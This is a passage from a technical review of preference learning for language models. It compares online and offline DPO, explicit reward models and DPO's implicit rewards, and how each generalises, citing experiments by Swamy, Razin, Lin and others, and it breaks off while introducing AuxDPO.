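Swamy and colleagues emphasise that online DPO still added 8.4 points to the offline policy, so varied data cannot be the whole explanation. But when both methods started from the fine-tuned model, online DPO's lead shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. They find this unsurprising, since online DPO was then only relabelling the same model's summaries. Yet the gap in difficulty between recognising good summaries and writing them had not changed, so we would expect a similar lead if the hypothesis were right. The smaller lead suggests that the source of the summaries accounted for much of the original gap. The change of labeller could also have contributed, since GPT-4o was also the final judge.

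Another explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to its reference. Yuda Song and colleagues proved in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) that offline methods need a dataset covering every response the policy might write, while online methods can manage with less. Swamy and colleagues point out that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not fully close the gap, and that some methods with no reference policy perform well. These are good reasons to think that weak regularisation explains only part of the gap. They also argue that both methods used the same regulariser, but this is less convincing, because the same formula can restrain a policy less well when it measures only the responses in a fixed dataset.

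Online training might also make optimisation easier, since redundant examples can still save computation, just as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku quicker to solve. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of posts used for online DPO. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. The further samples added little, but the first 93,000 pairs may already have provided most of the benefit.

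The remaining explanation is that explicit reward models generalise better than implicit ones. Swamy and colleagues confirmed this in their experiments, but they argue that it needs explaining too.

Online training can also help on tasks with automatically checkable rewards. *Aletheia* (2026) compared offline DPO with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, for training models that verify computer code. DPO trailed by 23.27 points on a best-of-N measure at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.65 at 14 billion. The simplicity of a learned reward model is unlikely to explain that gap. The smaller gap at 14 billion suggests that larger policies lose less by training offline, although the Pythia results show little sign of this between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

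### Two tasks meant to remove the gap

If the hypothesis is right, online training should stop helping on tasks where good answers are no easier to recognise than to produce. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks with Pythia 1.4B, and the advantage of online training disappeared or nearly disappeared on both.

The first task was to summarise a post in two words. When an answer is a single choice, as in the linear bandit, a policy's target should be no more complicated than the reward. Two-word summaries are close to a single choice, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. Offline DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and online DPO raised it only to 23.2%. The lower starting point doesn't explain this small gain, which in log odds is still only about a fifth of the gain from the same sequence of training on ordinary summaries.

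Shortening the answers also reduced the variety among samples, which were drawn at a temperature of 0.1. Suppose the policy's two leading options for each word have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The low temperature turns these odds of 1.5 to 1 into $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. All 25 two-word summaries would then be identical 42% of the time, leaving the reward model nothing to rank. With long summaries containing 40 such choices each, this would practically never happen. Online DPO may therefore have failed because its best and worst samples were too similar.

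Short answers are also easier for a policy class to represent, so misspecification would predict the same result. GPT-4o both wrote and labelled the training pairs for this task, so the data differed in source as well as in length. Answers of a few tokens may also be too long to remove the gap in principle, since Shi and colleagues prove an advantage for reward models with only two tokens.

In the second task, Swamy and colleagues kept summaries at their usual length but made the reward more complicated by using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. For example, "the dog ate homework" shares three words with "my dog ate my homework". That is three quarters of the summary and three fifths of the reference, which gives a score of 0.67. The model never sees the reference. A perfect verifier would have to store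 the reference for every post, and anyone with that list could produce perfect summaries by copying from it.

Offline DPO scored 0.354, a further round of online DPO gave 0.352, and a second offline pass gave 0.358. Online training did not help, even though the policy still had room to improve.

This matches the prediction, but a poor reward model would produce the same result. Because the references are hidden, a reward model can do little more on a new post than guess what a typical reference would contain. If its rankings are inaccurate, training on them should fail whether or not generation is harder than verification. The offline data were also unusually good. For each post, Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 summaries from the fine-tuned model and paired the best with the worst by the true ROUGE-L score. Offline DPO therefore already had samples from its own starting model and a strong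 contrast within each pair, two advantages that online DPO normally provides.

A more decisive experiment would vary only how hard it is to find the best policy for the reward, while keeping answer length, the source of the pairs and the reward model's accuracy fixed. Without such controls, the results on the two tasks support the hypothesis but do not rule out other explanations.

### A policy that ranks but cannot generate

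A related claim concerns ranking itself. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* suggests that DPO generalises less well because it learns to generate answers instead of learning to tell good ones from bad. Razin and colleagues challenge this idea. They consider tasks in which every answer is either correct or incorrect, and call a reward a *verifier with margin $\delta$* if it scores every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. They prove that an implicit reward can be such a verifier even though its policy satisfies

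$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le e^{\delta/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x).$$

The proof constructs the policy by multiplying the reference probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, keeping those of incorrect answers the same, and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. Every correct answer's implicit reward is then exactly $\delta$ above every incorrect answer's. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.5$ and the reference policy answers correctly once in a billion attempts. The factor is $e^5 \approx 148$, so the new policy ranks every pair correctly but still answers correctly only about once in seven million attempts.

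The factor does not depend on the prompt, but it can be very large. With $\beta = 0.01$ and a margin of 3.2, which corresponds to a loss of 0.04, it is $e^{320}$, or about $10^{139}$. The bound then places no real limit on how often the policy answers correctly. A margin over *every* incorrect answer multiplies the odds of a correct answer by at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so a policy with this margin would almost always answer correctly unless the reference's chance of doing so was astronomically small. A policy can therefore learn to verify and still generate poorly only if the margin is small relative to $\beta$, the reference almost never succeeds, or the margin holds for only some of the incorrect answers. The last condition usually holds in real training, which compares correct answers only with the incorrect ones in the dataset.

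The theorem also does not establish how large a network the policy needs. The constructed policy is the optimal policy for a reward of $\delta$ for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. Its exact next-token probabilities therefore depend on the soft values that make a policy's target complicated. The proof shows that this distribution exists, but not that a given transformer can represent it or that DPO will find it.

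A policy that only has to rank answers does not need to compute soft values. For example, it could copy the reference model until an answer is complete, then check the answer and set its probability of stopping accordingly. If the reference stops at this point with probability 0.9, the policy could stop with probability 0.9 after a correct answer and 0.009 after an incorrect one. With $\beta = 0.1$, and the end-of-response token included in the score, the correct answer has an implicit reward of 0 and the incorrect one has $0.1 \ln 0.01 \approx -0.46$. This policy needs little more than the reference model and a checker, and its ranking is as accurate as its checker. However, it is no more likely than the reference to write a correct answer, and it usually keeps writing after an incorrect one.

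Razin and colleagues tested their claim with the graph-route experiment mentioned earlier, in which Pythia-1B learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, round trips that visit every point of a graph exactly once. It is easy to check whether a proposed route is a Hamiltonian cycle, but no known method finds one efficiently in every large graph. Each of the 1,000 training graphs and 200 test graphs contained at least one.

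| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The results are averages over three runs. The implicit reward led by fewer than three of the 200 test pairs, so the experiment shows only that it did no worse. Graphs with eight or twelve points gave similar results, as did graphs with more or fewer connections.

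The policy generated no correct cycles, but each run sampled only one response per graph, for 3,600 responses in total. If a graph has only one Hamiltonian cycle, a random ordering of its ten points is correct about once in 181,000 attempts. Even a policy 50 times better than random ordering would produce only about one correct cycle, on average, in the whole experiment. DPO may therefore have improved generation by a large factor without a detectable effect. Even so, the policy ranked answers almost perfectly while being useless as a generator, which refutes the claim that accurate ranking requires competent generation.

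The task also suits a score built up token by token, because the model can check each step of a route as soon as it reads the next point, by looking for that connection in the prompt. Judging whether an essay's argument is coherent may require much more of the text, so an implicit reward might not match an explicit one as easily on essays.

Summarisation is a milder example of a policy ranking better than it writes. When Swamy and colleagues sampled several summaries from a DPO policy and kept the one with the highest implicit DPO reward, the win rate improved. DPO had therefore learned something about good summaries that the policy did not reliably use when writing them.

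### Where the two accounts conflict

Swamy and colleagues use their hypothesis to explain both why online training produces a better policy and why explicit reward models fit held-out comparisons better than implicit ones do. For the second, they argue that an implicit reward must learn something equivalent to a generator to fit the training set. Razin and colleagues' results contradict that argument, since their model fitted its training set perfectly but could not generate.

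The results do not contradict the explanation of policy quality. Razin and colleagues accept that generation–verification gaps may underlie performance differences between models trained by DPO and RLHF, and reject them only as an explanation for differences in ranking accuracy. Their experiment shows how DPO could fall behind, because a policy can satisfy the DPO loss by learning to recognise good answers without learning the earlier choices that lead to them. Reinforcement learning scores the answers the policy writes, so a policy like the one trained on Hamiltonian cycles would earn a low reward, however well it ranked the pairs.

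## Which method generalises better from the same comparisons?

An explicit reward model usually ranks new pairs more accurately than the implicit reward of a DPO policy trained on the same comparisons. The gap is a few percentage points in some tests and close to a hundred in one, but the DPO policy can be more accurate when the test pairs cover a different subject from the training pairs. All accuracies below are calculated from explicit or implicit rewards, not raw likelihood.

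### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

In an early systematic comparison, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of model from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, each on one of three datasets. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judged answers from many language models. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compared chatbots, and in HH-RLHF, people chose between a chatbot's answers. Lin and colleagues then tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five other datasets.

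Two further settings each changed only one thing. In one, the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles, while the same people judged the summaries. In the other, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but two versions of Llama 3 8B wrote the answers. Across all five settings, the implicit reward's accuracy on unfamiliar data was 3% lower on average, and 7% lower at worst.

The table averages the accuracies from the first three settings over the training datasets.

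| Starting model | Explicit, own dataset | Implicit, own dataset | Explicit, other datasets | Implicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.5% | 73.4% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 77.8% | 78.8% | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.6% | 77.8% | 67.3% | 64.1% |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO in 52% of the matched experiments, so neither method had an advantage. On other datasets, it outperformed DPO in more than 90%. Lin and colleagues say the two methods fit the training data comparably, but the accuracies they cite come from held-out pairs. The methods were therefore equally good at ranking new pairs similar to those in training, which an equal fit to the training data would not show.

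However, with Gemma 2B, the implicit reward was more accurate in 4 of the 15 combinations of training dataset and unfamiliar test dataset. In two of those four, the model was trained on Chatbot Arena and ranked answers from other general chat datasets.

The difference in ranking also affected the policies. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label fresh answers for two rounds of iterative DPO, starting from a Gemma 2B policy that beat GPT-4 on 10.1% of prompts in AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following. This rose to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

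### Is the reference policy to blame?

An explicit reward model scores the response as a whole, whereas the DPO reward adds up token log-probabilities and subtracts the reference policy's. To separate the effects of these two differences, Swamy and colleagues trained a third scorer that adds up token log-probabilities without a reference policy. On held-out human comparisons of summaries, the explicit reward model predicted the labels best, followed by the scorer without a reference policy and then the DPO reward.

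The methods ranked in the same order in best-of-N selection, where the summaries came from a policy rather than the human-labelled dataset. Summing token log-probabilities therefore seems to reduce accuracy even without a reference policy, and including the reference seems to reduce it slightly further.

The training settings weaken both conclusions. All three models had one pass through the data, but the whole-response model had a learning rate ten times higher than the other two and a batch size half as large, so the token-based scorers may have learned less. The scorer without a reference also used a $\beta$ of 1/53, while DPO used 1/20, so the comparison between them changed both the reference and $\beta$. The measure on held-out comparisons was the logistic loss, which depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Best-of-N selection depends only on the order, so the scale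 of the scores can't explain that result, although slower learning could.

Razin and colleagues ran similar controls in experiments where both methods had fitted the training pairs almost perfectly. The gap remained when they removed the reference policy. They also built an explicit reward model that averaged the hidden states of all response tokens instead of using only the last one. It generalised like an ordinary explicit reward model, so using hidden states from unfinished text doesn't explain the gap either.

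Another control kept the language model's output layer. The model read the prompt, the answer and a question asking whether the answer was correct, and its score was the probability of "Yes". After training on UltraFeedback, it ranked 71.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 75.2% for the explicit reward model and 64.6% for the implicit reward. It matched the explicit model on reworded and translated answers. The control is imperfect because its training loss was different, but it suggests that a score based on a token probability can still generalise well, and that the problem comes from using the probabilities of the answer's own tokens.

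### How one update spreads to other answers

To see why this matters, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on one pair changes the reward of an answer that is not in the pair. They assume that the backbone is frozen, so hidden states stay fixed and only the last layer changes. For an explicit reward model, a step with learning rate $\eta$ on the pair $(x, y_w, y_l)$ changes the reward of a new answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

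$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle \mathbf{h}_{\bar x, \bar y},\; \mathbf{h}_{x,y_w} - \mathbf{h}_{x,y_l} \big\rangle, \qquad g = \sigma\big(r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w)\big).$$

The factor $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and is largest when the model scores the rejected answer in the training pair far above the preferred one. The new answer's reward rises if its hidden state is more closely aligned with the preferred answer's than with the rejected answer's. Its wording affects this change only through the hidden state, and pretrained models tend to produce similar hidden states for texts with similar meanings.

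For an implicit reward, the step compares every token of the new answer with every token of the two training answers:

$$\Delta r_{\text{implicit}}(\bar x, \bar y) \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big[ S(y_w) - S(y_l) \Big], \qquad S(v) = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \rho_{k,j}(v)\, \big\langle \mathbf{h}_{\bar x, \bar y_{<k}},\, \mathbf{h}_{x, v_{<j}} \big\rangle.$$

Similar hidden states still matter, but the coefficient $\rho$ determines whether similarity raises the reward or lowers it:

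$$\rho_{k,j}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_j] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, v_{<j}) - \pi(v_j \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \big\langle \pi(\cdot \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}),\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, v_{<j}) \big\rangle.$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The next two are the probabilities of each token appearing in the other's place, and the last measures how similar the two next-token distributions are. $\rho$ is positive when the tokens match but can be negative when they differ. It is most likely to be negative when either token could easily have replaced the other, as synonyms can.

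Suppose a prompt asks for a one-word reply and the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.2, "no" 0.2 and "nope" 0.1. In the training comparison, "yes" is the preferred reply and "no" is the rejected one. The table shows how one small training step changes each word's implicit reward, in units of $\eta g \beta^2 \lVert \mathbf{h}_x \rVert^2$.

| Reply | Effect of preferring "yes" | Effect of rejecting "no" | Total change |
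|---|---|---|---|
| yes | +0.34 | +0.36 | +0.70 |
| certainly | −0.36 | +0.06 | −0.30 |
| no | −0.36 | −0.94 | −1.30 |
| nope | −0.26 | −0.04 | −0.30 |

When "yes" is preferred to "no", a DPO step raises the score of "yes". Because probabilities must sum to one, the other words lose probability, so "certainly" loses reward even though it means the same as "yes". "Nope" loses exactly as much, so the model learns nothing about which of those two is better. An explicit reward model would probably have raised the reward for "certainly" and lowered it for "nope", since their hidden states should resemble those of "yes" and "no".

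When the backbone is trainable, DPO can also generalise by changing the prompt's hidden state. A training step can move that state towards the unembedding row for "yes" and away from the row for "no". If the row for "certainly" resembles the row for "yes", the logit for "certainly" rises too. The formula leaves out this change to the hidden state. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that training the backbone adds further terms, and they rely on experiments with fully trainable models to show that these terms don't cancel the effect.

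### New answers and new prompts

The example is a special case of a theorem by Razin and colleagues, which assumes the following:

- The hidden states stay fixed throughout training.
- Every training response is a single token.
- Both kinds of model are able to rank every training pair correctly.
- Gradient descent uses a sufficiently small learning rate.
- The test responses are single tokens that never appear as responses in the training set.

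Under these conditions both models fit the training set perfectly, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts and however good the hidden states are. For a given prompt, all unseen tokens have the same implicit reward, so every test pair is a tie, which counts as half correct.

The explicit reward model can generalise better. During training, its head gradually aligns with the *max-margin separator*, the direction that divides preferred from rejected training answers by the widest margin. After enough training, it correctly ranks every test pair that this direction ranks correctly, though that could still be few pairs if the hidden states are badly organised.

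A result from 2024 seems to point the other way. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, the first version of *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, proved that DPO can generalise well to new prompts. They also study one-token responses and a frozen backbone. In their analysis, the influence of a training pair $i$ on the reward margin of a new pair is proportional to

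$$\langle \mathbf{d}_{\text{new}}, \mathbf{d}_i \rangle \;\times\; \langle \mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}, \mathbf{h}_i \rangle,$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ is a vector with a 1 in the position of the pair's preferred token, a −1 in the position of its rejected token and zeros elsewhere, and $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state of the pair's prompt. The first factor is 2 if both pairs prefer the same token to the same other token, −2 if they have opposite preferences between the same two tokens, and 0 if they have no tokens in common. Im and Li's theorem covers new prompts with familiar answers, where the factor can be 2. Razin and colleagues' theorem covers unseen answers, where it is always 0. The two results agree.

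Im and Li assume that prompts fall into $K$ pairs of clusters, one pair for each concept, such as a personality trait. Within a pair, one cluster contains statements that fit the concept and the other contains statements that don't. The concepts point in perpendicular directions in the hidden space, and each cluster has its own fixed preferred and rejected answer. With $Q$ training examples from each cluster, and several conditions on how tight the clusters are and how often they share tokens, the share of new pairs that DPO ranks incorrectly is, with high probability, at most

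$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}.$$

This simplified bound is far too loose to predict anything about real datasets. Even with one concept, it falls below 100% only when $Q$ exceeds about 5.6 billion, though Im and Li also prove a tighter version. Their analysis is more useful for explaining what helps generalisation. Concepts interfere less when their directions are nearly perpendicular, and many such directions require a wide hidden state. A larger model might therefore generalise better even if a smaller one could fit the same training pairs.

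Im and Li tested part of this by training all the parameters of Llama 2 7B with DPO on 1 to 16 "personas". The model read statements, such as one expressing a preference for low-risk investments, and had to answer yes or no. Margins grew more slowly with more personas, on both training and new statements. They varied the number of personas but not the width of the model, so the suggested benefit of width remains untested.

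### Rewording the answers

Razin and colleagues used prompts from the same Persona dataset to test changes in the answers instead. They took 80 training prompts and 40 test prompts about agreeableness and wrote four preferred answers that agreed with the statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected answers that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". They trained every parameter of four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for 50 passes through the data.

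| Answers | Prompts | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 100% | 100% |
| Reworded | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Reworded | Test | 100% | 1.9% |

With the original answers, the implicit reward transferred perfectly to new prompts, as Im and Li's analysis would suggest. With reworded answers, it was almost always wrong, even on prompts it had trained on. Learning rates and values of $\beta$ above and below the defaults gave similar results. The explicit models had a good starting point because the hidden states of the untrained models already contained the right distinction. The max-margin separator, computed before training, ranked all the reworded pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the base models.

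The theorem does not fully explain an accuracy of 2%, since random guessing would give 50%. The wording of the test answers may be responsible. The reworded agreeing answers were "My response would be certainly" and "My response would be absolutely". Half of the rejected training answers also began with "My", but none of the preferred ones did. A policy that had learned to avoid opening with "My" would therefore give these test answers a low reward whatever came next. The reworded disagreeing answers began with "I lean toward", which no training answer did.

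If this explanation is right, the result still shows a strong dependence on particular tokens, but the 2% figure reflects four test sentences. If the agreeing answers had begun with "In my view", accuracy might have been high for equally superficial reasons.

### From chat to mathematics and back

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues used the chat and mathematics experiments in which both methods fitted their training pairs almost perfectly. The 2,000 chat pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the 1,000 mathematics pairs were correct and incorrect solutions from RewardMATH. The seven test sets had 200 pairs each. Three were copies of the UltraFeedback test set in which GPT-4.1 reworded the answers or translated them into French or Spanish. Two came from the mathematics and code sections of RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark. Each accuracy is an average over 18 runs, with three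 random seeds for each of six models.

| Test pairs | Explicit, chat training | Implicit, chat training | Explicit, maths training | Implicit, maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
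| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

After chat training, the explicit reward model led the implicit reward by 10.6 points on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs. It also led on the reworded and translated pairs, averaging 66.5% to 60.2%. Razin and colleagues call rewording and translation *token-level shifts* because they change the words but keep the meaning. Under *domain shift*, from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit reward led 72.0% to 62.1%.

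The token-level evidence that implicit rewards depend more on exact wording is less clear than the averages suggest. If they do, changing the wording should hurt them more. Rewording lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7, though the implicit reward lost a larger share of its advantage over guessing, 46% compared with 26%. But translation into French, which changes nearly every word, lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 10.7 points and the implicit reward's by only 3.0.

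Razin and colleagues attribute the gap on ordinary pairs to the fact that new answers always differ in wording from the training answers, so even the ordinary test involves a mild token-level shift. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the gap was smallest in French.

Training on mathematics gives stronger evidence. Both methods ranked about 97% of held-out RewardMATH pairs correctly. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, whose solutions come from a different source, the explicit model reached 98.8% and the implicit reward fell to 51.5%. Only the explicit model learned a distinction that carried over to the second dataset. That distinction may have been an easy difference in style rather than mathematical correctness, since the model scored higher on the unfamiliar dataset than on RewardMATH.

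The explicit models also produced larger reward margins relative to the spread of their scores, 1.01 compared with 0.81 on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs. Razin and other colleagues had earlier found that larger margins help reinforcement learning, so an explicit reward model may be a better training signal than its ranking accuracy alone implies.

### Can either method claim a general advantage?

The reversal under domain shift depends heavily on one test set. After chat training, the two methods tied on RewardMATH, and the implicit reward led by 7.6 points on code and 22.4 on RewardBench mathematics. Without the RewardBench mathematics pairs, its average lead under domain shift would fall from 9.9 points to less than 4. After mathematics training, the explicit model had its largest lead on the same 200 pairs. The implicit reward ranked these solutions less accurately after training on mathematics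 than after training on chat.

Lin and colleagues' results on RewardBench also conflict with the reversal. On the benchmark's reasoning section, which covers mathematics and code, their Gemma 2B models trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0% with an explicit reward and 71.7% with an implicit one. The explicit reward also led after training on HH-RLHF, by 70.3% to 65.0%, but the implicit reward led after training on Chatbot Arena, by 73.6% to 62.0%. A change of subject therefore doesn't reliably favour either method, and which one does better can depend on the training data. Razin and colleagues leave the cause of the reversal to future work.

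Explicit reward models do better in every subject covered by a newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to what a particular user wants. Each item has four answers in different styles, with prompts that make one of them the best choice. For example, one prompt about armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation suitable for a workshop with teenagers.

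Zhou and Li compared two released models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone, the Tülu 3 reward model and the Tülu 3 DPO policy:

| Test | Reward model | DPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat pairs | 65.1% | 56.4% |
| Writing pairs | 62.4% | 56.0% |
| Reasoning pairs | 59.2% | 54.1% |
| Safety pairs | 63.9% | 55.0% |
| Average over pairs | 62.7% | 55.4% |
| Choosing the best of four answers | 39.3% | 31.1% |

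Guessing would give 50% on pairs and 25% on the choice among four. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because Zhou and Li did not train the two models themselves, and differences in training data or settings could explain part of the gap. Scores on the test also depend more on close attention to the prompt than on knowledge of which answers people generally like.

For a developer, the most relevant test pairs are those the reward will rank in use. In online training, these are usually the current policy's new answers to prompts similar to the training prompts. The evidence for that case fairly consistently favours explicit reward models, including Lin and colleagues' test with answers from a newer model, their iterative DPO experiment, and Swamy and colleagues' best-of-N results. For a reward trained on chat and then used on mathematics or code, the developer would have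 to test both methods.

### Too little capacity, or the wrong solution?

Lack of capacity to fit the training pairs explains almost none of the gap that Razin and colleagues measured. Both methods ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly, and DPO had far more trainable parameters in its last layer. Many functions can fit 2,000 comparisons, and the two methods learned different ones. The explicit reward model's function usually generalised better to similar data.

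The model class almost certainly contained better policies too. Adding the reworded answers to the training set would test this. If the trained policy then ranked both versions correctly, the class must already have contained such a policy, and training on the original answers alone had failed to select it. It would be surprising if a policy with at least a billion parameters could not rank both versions correctly for a few thousand pairs.

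Results from different amounts of data also hint at the cause of the gap. On UltraFeedback, Razin and colleagues found a gap of 10.6 points on held-out pairs after training on 2,000 comparisons. Lin and colleagues found an average gap of 1.7 points on the same dataset after training on about 100,000. More comparisons should not shrink a gap caused by a lack of capacity, because they give the model more to fit. But if training picks a poor solution from many that fit the data well, more comparisons should help by ruling out poor solutions. The two studies used different models and training settings, so this comparison is only suggestive.

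It also can't distinguish the token-cue explanation from Shi and colleagues' argument that a policy has a more complicated target to learn and so needs more data, because both predict a gap that shrinks as data grows. The Persona experiment fits the token-cue explanation better, since a complicated target doesn't particularly explain why reworded answers are ranked wrongly 98% of the time.

Model size might still matter indirectly. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the explicit model's lead on unfamiliar datasets fell from 3.7 points with Gemma 2B to 1.4 with Gemma 7B. But the lead was 3.2 points with Mistral 7B, which is about as large as Gemma 7B, so size can't be the only factor. A larger model starts with better hidden states, which could help an implicit reward generalise even if it fits the training pairs no better.

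For models of a billion parameters or more, most of the measured gap in ranking accuracy probably comes from the solution that training selects. These experiments cannot show exactly how much of the gap comes from capacity, because none varied the size of the model class while keeping the pretrained model fixed. The adapter experiment outlined earlier could show this if it also measured accuracy on new and reworded answers.

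## Can direct training be changed so that it needs less capacity?

Researchers have proposed many changes to DPO. Most change which policy training selects or provide better labels, but the policy still has to represent the same target. Of the proposals here, only removing the softmax could plausibly reduce the capacity needed, but the resulting model scores answers and may write poor ones.

### Scoring with raw logits

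*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) compared DPO with explicit reward models trained on the same summarisation pairs in the same order. DPO's implicit reward ranked validation pairs less accurately at all three model sizes, and the paper suggests that a reward made of log-probability differences may be harder to optimise. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, the workshop paper that claimed DPO needs more capacity, proposes removing the log-softmax from this reward.

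The output layer of a language model first gives every token $v$ a raw score, or *logit*, $z(v \mid x, y_{<k})$. The log-softmax turns a logit into a log probability by subtracting $\log C(x, y_{<k})$, where $C$ is the sum of $\exp z$ over the whole vocabulary. The paper's abstract contains no formula, but the natural reading is to skip the subtraction:

$$r_{\text{logit}}(x,y) = \beta \sum_k \big[ z_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) - z_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) \big] = r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) + \beta \sum_k \log \frac{C_\theta(x, y_{<k})}{C_{\text{ref}}(x, y_{<k})}.$$

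This score is no longer the log ratio of two probabilities because of the last term. For one-token answers that term cancels, as before, so the change has no effect.

With longer answers, the change can make the target simpler. In the earlier two-token example, AB had a reward of 1, every other response had 0, and $\beta$ was 1. A logit score can match these rewards exactly by raising the logit of B after A by 1 and changing nothing else. This works for any reference policy. A DPO policy also has to raise the probability of A as the first token, by an amount that depends on how often B follows A. The logit score doesn't need these soft values, so a smaller network might be able to represent it.

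However, the model no longer samples from the policy that is optimal for its own score. If the reference is a fair coin, sampling from the changed logits produces AB 36.6% of the time, while the optimal policy produces it 47.5% of the time. Training could even raise a preferred answer's score by adding the same amount to every logit at some point in the answer, which would leave the next-token probabilities there unchanged. The method therefore loses DPO's guarantee that, given an unrestricted policy class, the trained policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. *Differential Information* (2025) gives another reason to keep the log ratio. If the labels encode exactly the information needed to turn the reference policy into a target policy, the log ratio is the uniquely optimal form of reward for learning that target.

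Removing the softmax still leaves rare tokens with few examples to train their output weights, and it has only a limited effect on generalisation. In Razin and colleagues' formula for how one update affects other answers, the change removes every term in the coefficient $\rho$ except the one for identical tokens. Training would no longer push down the scores of synonyms of a preferred word, but with a frozen backbone it would not raise them either.

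The abstract reports that the change makes the implicit reward model more effective, but it gives no figures and mentions no test at different model sizes. An explicit reward head also avoids soft values and has far fewer output weights.

### A token-level reward for PRIME

A logit score still gives each token its own reward, which is useful if a different model does the writing. The workshop paper suggests using it in PRIME, a reinforcement learning method for mathematics and programming that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced. PRIME starts with two trainable copies of one language model, a policy and an implicit reward model. In each round:

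1. The policy writes four answers to each prompt, and an automatic checker marks them right or wrong.
2. The reward model trains on these marks, with its log ratio for the whole answer as the score.
3. Each token's log ratio becomes a reward for that token.
4. The policy trains on the token rewards and the checker's marks together.

The token rewards help the policy learn which parts of an answer mattered. Labels for individual steps would do this too, but Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, estimate that one common way of collecting them takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ordinary reward model.

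PRIME, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks after 240 steps, compared with 36.9% for training on the checker's marks alone. Cui and colleagues also found that a 32-billion-parameter model gained more than a 7-billion-parameter one. But the policy and the reward model were both larger in that comparison, and the smaller model was specialised for mathematics, so the result does not show whether the policy or the reward model needed the capacity.

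PRIME would lose a theoretical property if the softmax were removed. Yuan and colleagues prove that the sum of the log ratios up to a given token equals the soft value of the learned reward at that point. The proof depends on next-token probabilities summing to one, so it fails for raw logits.

The practical loss may be small. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that these token rewards are unreliable even with the softmax. Training checks only the total reward for each complete answer, and many ways of dividing that total among tokens fit equally well. This is compatible with Yuan and colleagues' proof that the partial sums are exact soft values of the *learned* reward, because that reward may be wrong for the many continuations that training never checked.

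Gao, Chen and colleagues instead train the average log ratio at every point in an answer to predict whether the finished answer will be correct. This raised Qwen3-0.6B's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for finding faulty steps in mathematical solutions from 25.4 to 39.1, and its accuracy in best-of-N selection from 26.3% to 28.1%. The network was the same size, so the older method had produced a worse solution than the network could represent.

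Yuan and colleagues also found that models that scored responses well did not necessarily generate good ones. Of the implicit reward models they trained, only the one that was worst at scoring improved as a policy. This supports using separate models for scoring and generating responses, as PRIME does, but that gives up DPO's main simplification.

### Correcting for a restricted policy class

Gopalan and colleagues keep the policy as it is and give the reward extra freedom during training. Their method, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number $\delta$, an *offset*, to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. If $m_i$ is the implicit reward margin of pair $i$, the loss is

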